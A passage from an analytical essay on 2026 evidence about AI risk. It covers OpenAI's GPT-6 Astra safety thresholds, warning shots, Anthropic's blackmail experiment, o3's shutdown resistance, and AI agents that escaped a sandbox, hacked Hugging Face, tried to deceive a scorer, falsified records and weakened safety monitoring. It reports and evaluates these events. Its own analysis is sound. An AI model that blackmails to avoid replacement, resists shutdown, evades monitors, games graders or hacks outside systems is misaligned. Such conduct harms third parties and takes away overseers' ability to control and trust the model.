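| After the Hugging Face break-in in July | Its research systems needed stronger protection | Two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release, including some Astra training | Other work, once each task had passed a security check |
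| 7 August | Astra might be Critical | Internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | Work on Astra that did meet them |
| 18 August | The same | Its largest planned training run, and many other tasks | Smaller training runs and tests |
| 28 August | The large run now had adequate protection | Some small experimental runs | The large run, which it restarted |
| 1 September | Astra was Critical, and its safeguards were good enough for release | The same small runs | Preparations for release |
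| 3 September | The same | Its strongest cyber functions, except for selected users | Release to selected organisations, then to paying customers |

It is not clear that the two-week pause was the promised halt. On 18 August OpenAI described it as part of a slowdown that it attributed to both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra, but on 1 September it described the pause as a response to the break-in. If the later account is right, the clearest stoppage of the summer was a reaction to an incident, and OpenAI might have paused even without thresholds in its policy.

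Reaching the threshold delayed projects and increased the computing power they needed. From 7 August, OpenAI monitored every use of Astra with tools, including its written reasoning. It estimated that this monitoring added about 20% to the computing power the monitored work required. If staff could not confirm within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false, the company expected them to stop the work. Many projects waited while engineers moved them to more isolated computers. Twenty-seven days passed between the first announcement and the release.

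### Whether OpenAI kept its rule

Whether OpenAI had to halt work depends on when the rule took effect. If it applied only once OpenAI was sure Astra had reached Critical, it took effect around 1 September, when the company said it already had suitable safeguards, and there was nothing left to halt. But the framework also requires extra protection during development for any model "forecasted to reach" Critical, and Astra met at least that condition by 7 August. OpenAI seems to have accepted this, since it tightened security at once.

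The rule also lets development resume once OpenAI has *specified* adequate safeguards, which is much easier than putting them in place. The company listed stricter controls in its first announcement, and by 18 August it had defined new security requirements and begun to meet them. On a literal reading, the halt could have ended within days or even hours. Elsewhere, the framework sets a stricter condition that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. That test is more sensible, and it explains why some projects stayed on hold for weeks.

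OpenAI is most open to criticism over the word "halt" in its rule. Some training and testing of Astra continued throughout August because it met the new security rules. Anyone who took "halt" to mean that all work on a Critical model would stop, even briefly, would say that OpenAI broke the rule. OpenAI could answer that the rule was meant to prevent unsafe development, and that it stopped the unsafe part.

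On balance, OpenAI followed the rule's purpose more closely than its wording. It told the public within a day, accepted real delays and did not release its first Critical model until it had stronger safeguards. It did not halt development in the ordinary sense of the word, though people could still disagree about whether its actions counted as a halt.

OpenAI also wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it only announced a rewrite on 18 August, when Astra already existed. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the framework dates from 2023. The company therefore put off deciding what protection a Critical model needs until it had one, and then made that decision under pressure to release the model. By late November it had outlined its current practice in OpenAI's *Managing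 frontier AI risk*, but it does not seem to have published a new framework.

### Whether the safeguards were good enough

OpenAI substantially restricted Astra's cyber functions. It tested whether the model would write a working demonstration of an attack, which defenders use to judge how serious a flaw is. Astra did so in 2.4% of tasks with the public safeguards and in 92% with the access that OpenAI gives approved defenders. The public model could therefore write these demonstrations but would nearly always refuse.

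Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI admitted the limits would also block some legitimate efforts by businesses and public agencies to repair their systems. The safeguards could also interrupt ordinary work. On 5 November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, so it was still developing the ability it had restricted.

In OpenAI's test of attempts to talk a model out of its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 59%. That is a large improvement, but if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who made ten would have a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and the test used deliberately difficult requests and left out other protections, such as classifiers that block dangerous answers and bans on suspicious accounts. OpenAI thinks that a general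 method of getting past the refusals probably exists for any model of this kind, and it aims to make finding one slow and costly.

The other danger was that Astra might attack something without being asked. OpenAI tested whether models would attack the surrounding systems when given the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Six days after the release, the company added a caution that a model with no failures in such tests is not necessarily reliable elsewhere. This proved justified on 28 September, when the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra made unauthorised attacks in its simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

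Monitoring was supposed to catch what training missed, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, acknowledged that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. The monitor for customers runs alongside the model's work, so a harmful action can finish before the monitor intervenes. These weaknesses do not prove that the release was a mistake, because an attacker would have to get past several layers of safeguards. But they make it a matter of opinion whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk, since the framework sets no required level of confidence. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had criticised this gap in 2025. Astra was the first Critical model to raise the question, and OpenAI has still not given a number for the confidence it requires.

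### The model OpenAI did not release

Less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company confirmed to reporters on 28 September that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's work on safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, was more prone to deception than earlier models, and was more inclined to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

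These are faults in how the model tends to behave, while OpenAI's High and Critical levels describe capabilities. No newly crossed capability threshold explains the decision. The closest basis for it in the framework is a list of arguments that a company could make for a model's safety. One of them is that the model shows very few signs of deception or scheming. OpenAI may have concluded that it could no longer make that argument for GPT-6.1 Astra, but it has not said so.

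The decision is some of the best evidence that OpenAI will give up revenue for safety. It came a day before the company's annual developer event, and some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic's models. Their response also supports Anthropic's view that an AI developer that holds back alone loses ground to rivals.

The episode is harder to use as a warning sign because OpenAI did not publish the level required to pass or how far below it the model fell. Outsiders could not tell whether an earlier model would have passed, or whether the next one passed because it was better or because the required level had changed. OpenAI said it would keep building on the same base model while it worked on the faults, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

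### Discoveries that outsiders cannot check

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing models they had not released. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies now plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than planned.

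Outsiders could examine evidence about Astra. Irregular ran its own tests, and the makers of the affected software can check each flaw that OpenAI reports to them. People without secret briefings, however, have to rely on official confirmation of the cryptographic findings. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use. It too saw no immediate threat. Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to the new standards.

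This is good evidence that the weaknesses are real, because a false claim would embarrass two competing companies and two governments, and specialists will eventually learn the details. It is much poorer evidence of how serious they are, since "weakness" could mean anything from a method that saves an attacker a little time to one that makes an algorithm useless. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, which rules out one of the worst possibilities. It is also unclear how much of the discovery was the models' own work, and a skeptic would need to know that before treating the discovery as a sign of dangerous ability.

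The companies could make the claim easier to check later without revealing anything now. Each could publish a digital fingerprint of its full write-up, which is a short code computed from the document. Nobody could reconstruct the document from the code, but anyone could check that the two match once the document is released. This would prove what the company knew in December 2026, provided the weakness is not in the fingerprinting method. An independent panel of cryptographers could also read the work in confidence and publish a rating of how severe the weakness is.

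Thresholds seem to have had little influence on how the companies handled this. Only OpenAI has thresholds for cybersecurity, but both companies informed the government, restricted access to the findings and began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop similar attacks. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research, but the companies' statement did not announce a pause.

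### Companies judging themselves

In each of these cases, the company that stood to profit from a model also decided whether it was too dangerous. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. The leaders approved Astra's safeguards based on an internal report, and the public saw a summary. Keeping parts of such a report secret is reasonable because they could help attackers, but secrecy also hides any weak reasoning.

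The conflict of interest makes some of a company's findings less believable than others. Its all-clear is weaker evidence than an outsider's whenever it has more reason to overlook a problem. Suppose, using invented error rates, that a company checking its own model would miss or explain away half of all real dangers, that an independent tester would miss a tenth, and that each would clear 98% of harmless models. The concerned person from the earlier examples starts out believing there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous. An all-clear from the independent tester lowers that to about 2.5%, while one from the company lowers it only to about 11%.

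Admitting danger usually brings a company delay, extra cost and unwelcome attention, so OpenAI's finding that Astra was Critical is more credible than its finding that the safeguards were good enough for release. The company announced both findings on 1 September.

Jackson gives OpenAI credit for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra but calls it negligent to leave such decisions to any private company. He argues that even if OpenAI keeps behaving sensibly, companies that are behind will be tempted to ignore safety concerns to catch up. He also notes that OpenAI seemingly waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had got into government medical data. When companies judge themselves, the public can praise them only for the restraint they announce and cannot see the doubtful cases they quietly decided in their own favour.

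The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July, but OpenAI denied it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, explains that the two accounts agree on most of the facts: senior staff in existing teams now handle biological and cyber risk separately. OpenAI says they all report to Jain. The new structure may work just as well, and specialists may understand their subjects better. But the change came a few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and a week before the first finding on Astra, and outsiders learned of it from a newspaper.

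The best defence of self-assessment is that it is fast. OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra within days because its staff had the model, the tools and the authority to act. A regulator who had to request access might have taken months. Speed is a reason to let the company raise the alarm, but a much weaker reason to let it alone declare that the danger is under control.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would independently assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. The published procedures cover disputes, interviews with employees, conflicts of interest and the timing of publication. The pilot is more than most developers have offered. Its value will depend on whether the assessors can publish findings that OpenAI dislikes, and do so before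 the model is on sale.

### The charge that danger is good advertising

Many skeptics think that when an AI company calls its model dangerous, it is really boasting that the model is powerful. OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra gave them an example. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) took its headline from the company's slogan. The model's cybersecurity ability had slowed its release in August, but in September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Astra the best model in the world for cybersecurity, among other things, and told customers that the extra time spent on safety had been "worth the wait".

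Jackson expected people to make the same charge about GPT-6.1 Astra. He accepts that talk of danger has helped AI companies seem important, but replies that many of the people who build these systems sincerely fear them, and that there are signs that investors react badly to such warnings. Neither reply does much to answer the charge, because sincerity is hard to measure and share prices move for many reasons.

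A company that wanted only publicity might announce that its model was a brilliant hacker. It would be less likely to announce that its model deceives people and ignores instructions, because customers want to trust a model with their email and money. By this reasoning, the announcement about GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain as advertising than the one about Astra. A skeptic could still suspect that the model was disappointing and that safety was the more flattering excuse. OpenAI could answer by publishing the model's scores on both ability and alignment.

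A claim can also be both good publicity and true. The people who maintain V8 can tell whether the two new flaws credited to Astra are real, whatever OpenAI hoped to gain by mentioning them. The charge of marketing is a good reason to discount adjectives such as "critical" and to distrust results that only the company has seen, but not to dismiss Irregular's report of 86 solved challenges or its finding that Astra beat no fully hardened target, which OpenAI published in the same report.

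## Incidents and staged demonstrations as evidence

A company decides how much of its own safety testing to publish, but it can't always control what people learn about an incident. The victim has records too, and may go to the police before the company knows what has happened. Instead of waiting for an incident, researchers can stage a situation in which a model might misbehave and see whether it does. They know the conditions of such a demonstration, but critics doubt that the model would act the same way anywhere else. Incidents happen in the real world, but people argue about their causes because nobody controlled the conditions.

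### What makes an event a warning shot

A warning shot is a real event that does limited damage and shows that much greater damage is possible. A near miss also shows this, but luck or a safeguard prevents the harm. An ordinary accident does damage without giving reason to expect much worse, as when a shop loses a little money because its chatbot promised a customer a discount that doesn't exist. In a staged demonstration, researchers invent the situation, so any victims are fictional.

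People sometimes recognise a near miss only afterwards. In late June 2026, OpenAI's agents took control of one of the company's internal services, and on 4 July their activity crashed it. Staff treated this as a security fault and repaired it. The incident looked much more serious after agents in the same series of tests broke into another company.

How much a warning shot should persuade people depends partly on whether they can tell that AI caused it. If someone used AI to help start an epidemic, the harm could be terrible, but investigators might never prove that AI had contributed. The harm also has to be visible, which it often isn't when an intruder copies data and leaves everything working. There must be reason to think that the same ability or tendency would do far more damage in a more capable model or a more important computer system. Finally, a response must be available, because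 frightened people soon go back to what they were doing if there is nothing they can vote for or pay for.

An incident is stronger evidence if it has a clear cause and a link to worse harm. Visible harm and an available response mostly affect whether people act on that evidence, so a near miss can be excellent evidence and still lead to no action.

### A test that invited blackmail

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, an experiment on 16 leading models from several developers. The researchers put a model in charge of email at an invented company and gave it a harmless business goal. The emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. Without being told to, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used the affair to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

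When the researchers removed both the planned replacement and any conflict between the model's goal and the company's, the blackmail almost disappeared. When they instructed Claude Opus 4 not to endanger people or use personal affairs as leverage, its blackmail rate fell sharply to 37%, which is still alarming for behavior the instructions forbade.

The 96% figure comes from a scenario in which the researchers deliberately left the model few other ways to protect its goal, and Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. By Mayo's standard, the experiment is a severe test of the claim that these models could resort to blackmail without being asked, because a model that would never do so would have scored zero. It hardly tests how often they would do it in an ordinary office.

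### The role-play objection

The obvious objection is that the setting was contrived. Real inboxes rarely contain both a threat to the reader and the means of defeating it, but stories often do, and language models are trained on many stories. On this view, the model was continuing a thriller that the researchers had started, so its behaviour is weak evidence of how it would treat a real executive.

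*Lessons from a Chimp*, a 2025 critique of AI scheming research, compares that research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, who learned many signs and seemed to combine them into sentences. When Terrace studied the video recordings, he concluded that Nim was mostly copying signs his teachers had just made. The ape-language researchers wanted to find language, relied on striking anecdotes, and lacked a clear theory of what would count as language. *Lessons from a Chimp* finds the same weaknesses in studies of scheming and recommends proper controls and more careful use of words such as "wants" and "pretends".

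Another experiment from 2025 shows why that advice matters. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI, gave models simple mathematics problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When told to allow the shutdown, o3 still prevented it in 7 of 100. Many people took this as a sign of self-preservation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then told the model explicitly that the shutdown took priority over the problems, and it stopped resisting. The original instructions had conflicted, and much of what looked like self-preservation was probably an attempt to finish the work.

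This criticism applies less to the blackmail experiment, which had control conditions and reported rates instead of anecdotes. The instructions that reduced blackmail to 37% were also clear.

In one variation, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. This suggests that the model was not merely role-playing, since a model acting out a story should have been at least as willing to blackmail when it treated the story as fiction. But the researchers did not control what the model wrote, so something else about those runs could explain both the statement and the blackmail. The result is also a reason to doubt reassuring tests, since a model may behave better when it thinks it is being tested.

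People who take the demonstrations seriously reply more simply that a model playing a villain can do real damage if it has a real email account. They are right, and that is enough to justify limiting what models can access. But it doesn't show how often ordinary work would prompt a model to act this way. Showing that would require observing models misbehave in situations nobody scripted.

### The attack on Hugging Face

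In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could hack. In each task, an agent had to break into one piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep off the internet and separate from one another. It had left off some of the safeguards it uses for customers so the test would show the models' full ability.

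Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test included 198 tasks that none of the company's models had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed when they began to communicate.

They did so on 8 July by leaving messages in a service that all of them used to obtain software. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who investigated for METR, give the fullest outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board by 13 July. Some agents gave others assignments. The agents also developed rules for reserving shared equipment and vetoing one another's plans. Late in the week, they began signing messages cryptographically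 after one agent had accidentally impersonated another.

Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the hidden code for any task, and they could have passed by submitting it. But they had concluded from the published description of the test that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the code. They spent days trying to deceive this scorer, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

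Some of the agents expected to find clues about the scorer on Hugging Face's computers. About 700 agents took part in the attack that followed. OpenAI reports in its technical account that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained internal credentials and copied four private collections of code. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at once, and the investigators don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

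Other agents turned back to OpenAI's network and by 19 July had full control of a research cluster. An alert that day finally made the company investigate. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had publicly announced the break-in, OpenAI connected it with the agents' activity. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had already gone to the police without knowing whose models were responsible.

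### What the agents were after

OpenAI's first explanation, which Fortune (2026) reported on 21 July, was that the models had been "hyperfocused" on obtaining test solutions. Wijk and colleagues revised this five weeks later. They used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as showing an interest in the scorer and 89 as showing an interest in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The main purpose seemed to be learning about the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30.

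Stealing answers is a familiar kind of cheating, but a model that studies how its overseer works in order to deceive it is practising a skill that could also defeat oversight by people. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, agents had falsified part of the record of what they did. The examples were small trials and easy to spot. In every case the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, but people also read those records.

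Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One wrote that the task was impossible and "peers doing it", then continued. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it. A few refused. Others applied limits inconsistently. For example, one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset and another vetoed the idea as manipulation, although both were using a computer that agents had broken into. None of the agents in the records told a human what was happening, and at most six considered it.

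The inquiry behind these findings had unusual constraints. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could cover and could remove confidential material from their report. They addressed only seven questions, which they had agreed on with the company. They had no access to the internal research model that powered about 95% of the agents. GPT-5.6 Sol powered the other 5%, and the investigators had to use it to read most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. They could not rule out that it had misled them. Wijk and colleagues also admit that they considered how their report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. They still stand by their conclusions, and they took no payment.

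The explanation of the agents' motive is better supported than the percentages. Agents that already had the codes had little reason to steal them, and OpenAI now agrees that many continued because of the check they expected the scorer to make.

### Ability, tendency and a leaky sandbox

The attack is strong evidence of capability. The agents found unreported flaws, combined them across several organisations' systems, and got into a working company that had not agreed to take part. Together they achieved things that the investigators think no single agent of similar ability could have. The attack also shows some limits, since the agents overwrote one another's work, drew confident conclusions from very little data, and never found the general method of fooling the scorer they were looking for.

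The evidence about propensity is also strong, but narrower than it may seem. The agents crossed a line they had identified themselves, but they did so in a hacking test with an unsolvable task, a large budget and hundreds of other agents urging them on. OpenAI later found that models were more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems when it added the instructions and software used in customers' versions. Because the tendency depends so much on the setting, it is a poor basis for predicting what a model will do in an ordinary conversation. It is a better guide to what may happen inside AI companies, which test their strongest models with the fewest restraints.

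Skeptics emphasise the poor containment. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, argues from a security engineer's perspective that OpenAI ran hostile code in a sandbox (an isolated computer environment) that wasn't designed for it. Every agent could reach a shared component connected to the outside, an error that the field has understood for decades. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists further failures. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the agents' activity, but they advised that the test could continue. OpenAI had tools for monitoring models' written reasoning but had not switched them on for these tests. It estimates that the current version of these tools would have raised the alarm more than a day before the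 break-in.

Horatau is right that better engineering would have prevented this attack, but the attack still reveals something about AI. Weak controls show little about a model that stays inside them, but a model that gets past several controls and into someone else's system has shown what it can do. The same sandbox would probably have held the models of 2024. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

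Poor containment may also have contributed to the model's behaviour. The research model behind most of the attack had trained during the weeks when agents could already reach the internet and leave one another messages. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more frequent over a training run that contributed to this model, and OpenAI says training reinforced them. Weak containment during training can therefore teach a model to look for security gaps, so the security failure and the model's tendencies are not competing explanations.

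The attack meets the definition of a warning shot because it was real, the damage was limited, and Booth notes that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. It is a warning about agents that escape their developer's control and do serious damage through computers. It is weak evidence about the further steps that would lead to human extinction, such as agents surviving a determined effort to remove them.

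### The Medicare breach and OpenAI's list of cases

After the attack, OpenAI searched its records for other misbehaviour. On 25 September, it disclosed that it had notified "dozens of third parties" that its models might have bypassed their security, disrupted their services or otherwise affected their websites (Marcus, 2026, *OpenAI’s security fiasco explodes*). Governments, universities and public agencies ran some of the sites.

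One of them was an Australian portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. An OpenAI agent breached it in June, and the Australian government did not find out until September. Information Age reported in November that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and that the government was planning stricter rules for AI. The breach adds little to the Hugging Face attack as evidence of what AI can do. The delay matters more, because an incident can't serve as a warning while the public doesn't know about it.

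Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many agents ran in those months and how thoroughly the company searched. The cases are also unlikely to be independent. If several came from related models trained in the same leaky environment, they are repeated observations of one problem. Marcus complains that OpenAI called its models' attacks "interactions" and revealed the facts slowly.

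The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of such incidents across all the major AI companies before the attack on Hugging Face, and that, according to METR, Anthropic had described agents that escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks. This makes it harder to attribute the incidents to one company's carelessness.

ABC News reported that OpenAI described two more cases on 20 October. Agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. These cases caused no known damage outside the company, but they are more relevant to loss of control than the Medicare breach because the agents interfered with the monitoring meant to catch them.

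### Whom the events moved

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Collecting so many signatures probably took more than a week, so the attack may have hastened a campaign already under way.

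In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. All four had warned about AI for years, so it is hard to tell how much the summer's events changed their minds. They also run companies that new rules might protect from competitors. When Amodei set out a plan for legislation in November, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the firms it is supposed to restrain.

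California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state claims that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The state can make that case without believing that AI threatens civilisation, and someone who agrees entirely with Horatau could support the lawsuit. The lawsuit may do more to change how companies run their tests than an argument about superintelligence would.

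Many skeptics accepted the facts but rejected how others interpreted them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a widely read account of secret AI "civilizations" that had risen and fallen inside OpenAI. Marcus (2026) objected to it in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. The neuroscientist Anil Seth also objected and thought its language dangerously misleading, but he still said that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things" and that testing and sandboxing needed massive improvement.

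Their objection is a useful check on the evidence. METR's investigators say the agents showed "altruism" and accepted "sacrifice". Without those words, the finding is that agents repeatedly took steps that lowered their own chance of passing and gave other agents information. That is still surprising, and a problem for anyone who relies on keeping agents apart. The claim that the agents formed a society with loyalties is harder to support without such language.

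Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, goes further than Marcus. He argues that the agents were neither cheating nor hacking, but followed a logical path to an outside server after OpenAI failed to restrict them. He blames the panic on journalists and other observers who accepted the industry's account of its own power. The revised explanation of the motive supports his advice to wait for the facts. But agents opened that path only by exploiting unknown flaws, and many wrote that they had no authority to take it, which seems to fit any reasonable definition of hacking.

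Some people were right not to change their estimates much. Suppose the concerned person from the earlier examples, who puts the danger at 20%, had thought that an incident like this was 80% likely by the end of 2026 if the danger was real and 50% likely if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.6, so the estimate rises only to about 29%. Suppose the skeptic had put those probabilities at 30% and 5%. The ratio is 6, so the skeptic learns much more from the incident, but the estimate still rises only from 0.12% to about 0.7%. The skeptic would say "very unlikely" both before and after, and an observer might wrongly conclude that the evidence had no effect.

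Public statements are a poor measure of who changed their mind, since the people who speak up usually had strong opinions already. The Forecasting Research Institute could measure this better by asking the respondents to its June survey the same questions again and comparing their answers.

### Whether people get used to the signs

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that any warning shot will make the world take the danger seriously. In *The Lemoine Effect*, part of the online material for their book, they name the problem after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom people ridiculed for saying that the company's chatbot was sentient. They think the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm before the technology justifies it, and others correctly dismiss it. The subject is then hard to raise again, even after the technology improves, because people have concluded that only fools worry about it.

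*Will there be warning shots?* (August 2025) says that the signs up to then had appeared in the least worrying way possible. Models had tried to escape, but rarely, and only in contrived experiments. It predicts that "When the AIs try a little harder to escape tomorrow, it won't be news".

Eleven months later, agents escaped a sandbox and broke into a company, and newspapers, governments and the heads of the leading AI companies all responded. The strong form of the claim failed as a prediction about public attention, because years of staged escapes had not made people indifferent to a real one.

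OpenAI staff saw the message board in May and the agents' activity in June, in mild forms, but did not stop the tests. Familiarity may have been part of the reason, since models had been cheating on tests for years, mostly in trivial ways. But OpenAI's account points at least as much to poor communication, because the leaders who handled the July outage did not know what another team had seen in May. Clear rules about whom to tell can correct poor communication, but it is much harder to make people feel alarmed by something they see every week.

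The claim has a weakness as a general law. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the early dismissals are correct, so they can't count each one as a failure to respond. The failure would be to keep dismissing signs after they had become stronger. To recognise that failure, people would have to say what a serious sign would look like when they dismiss a mild one. Critics reasonably set aside the blackmail experiment because researchers had written the plot, but most of them could have added that knowing misconduct would count if it happened in a setting nobody had designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face attack comes close to that, although the agents had been given a hacking task.

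Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that AI companies can't learn from failures as engineers do. When fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace the probable cause to particular wires and redesign the spacecraft. AI companies, they say, just retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare. The inquiries of August 2026 went further, identifying impossible tasks, excessive persistence, training in teamwork and a shared service as likely causes, each of which suggests a remedy. But OpenAI says only that reinforcement "may have contributed" to the model's habits, which is much less specific than NASA's finding.

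### Sputnik and COVID-19

Other people expect that a large enough event will force governments to act. The typical concerned participant in the 2023 forecasting experiment seems to have assumed something like this, since they thought two AI disasters would make a final catastrophe less likely. The two most cited historical cases support different conclusions.

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Informed Americans already knew about Soviet bombs and missiles, but the satellite made the danger plain to everyone. Within a year Congress had passed a large education spending programme, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget was about three times its level before the launch.

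COVID-19 killed millions of people. Experts had warned for years that dangerous viruses escape from laboratories, and nobody knows for certain whether this one did. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a small chance that it did should have led governments to ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Governments quickly closed schools and paid for vaccines during the pandemic, but mostly failed to restrict research that might cause another. Yudkowsky and Soares say this research was still largely unrestricted in August 2025, and that the subject had become so political that a ban might be harder to achieve than before.

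| | Cause | Harm | Link to worse harm | Response at hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik | Undisputed | None, but anyone with a suitable radio could hear it | A rocket that can launch a satellite can carry a warhead | More money for science, schools and rockets |
| COVID-19 | Still disputed | Millions of deaths | A deadlier virus could spread the same way | Vaccines and treatment, or limits on risky research |
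| Hugging Face attack | AI agents, though people dispute how much to blame the sandbox | One company's private data and the cost of repairs | The same behaviour in a hospital or power grid | Better isolation and monitoring, or limits on AI development |

The size of the harm explains very little here, since Sputnik hurt nobody. A clear cause helped, as did a response that gave money to scientists, teachers and manufacturers. Restricting virus research would have taken something away from people who could object, based on an unproven cause.

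Sputnik started a race, so it is an uncomfortable precedent for anyone who hopes that a shock will slow AI down. After an AI disaster, governments might likewise decide that they need more capable AI to defend themselves, or that they must get it before their rivals do. Yudkowsky and Soares expect companies to make that argument if a terrorist ever uses AI to create a pandemic. They also point to the attacks of 11 September 2001. US officials who already wanted a war with Iraq used the attacks to justify overthrowing its government, which had little to do with the attacks.

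Shocks have also produced restraint. The Chernobyl disaster led to stricter nuclear safety standards, and investigations of air crashes have made flying very safe. In those cases, investigators could establish the cause, and regulators had the authority to act on the findings.

The response to the Hugging Face attack has followed this pattern so far. OpenAI took the measures that were ready and within its power, such as stronger isolation, wider monitoring and a temporary pause in some training. Industry-wide limits need a law, and in November Amodei was still describing the one he wanted. Governments could adopt a measure between these two without first agreeing about superintelligence. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and independent researchers to investigate the worst of them, or at least to review the company's own investigation. With a legal right of access, those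 researchers would not have to let the company choose which dates they could examine.

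## Why the evidence may come too late

A warning sign helps only if people have time to respond to it. Someone has to detect it, others have to confirm that it is real, the people with the power to respond have to agree on what to do, and then they have to do it. The sign comes in time if

time to detect + time to confirm + time to agree + time to act < time from the sign to the harm

A weak sign that appears two years before the harm can be worth more than conclusive proof that appears a week before it.

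### How far models advance during a delay

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which the model should succeed half the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that in METR's current fit, the time horizon of leading models has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. That is much faster than the seven-month doubling time Bengio and colleagues gave for the whole period since 2019.

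If D is the doubling time, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(t/D) during a delay of length t. The table shows this growth for a model that starts with a 12-hour horizon, about what Claude Opus 4.6 had in early 2026. METR needs at least one or two weeks to test a model, and between August and October 2026 it spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The AI news outlet Transformer warned that legislation might take 24 months after a model crossed a threshold.

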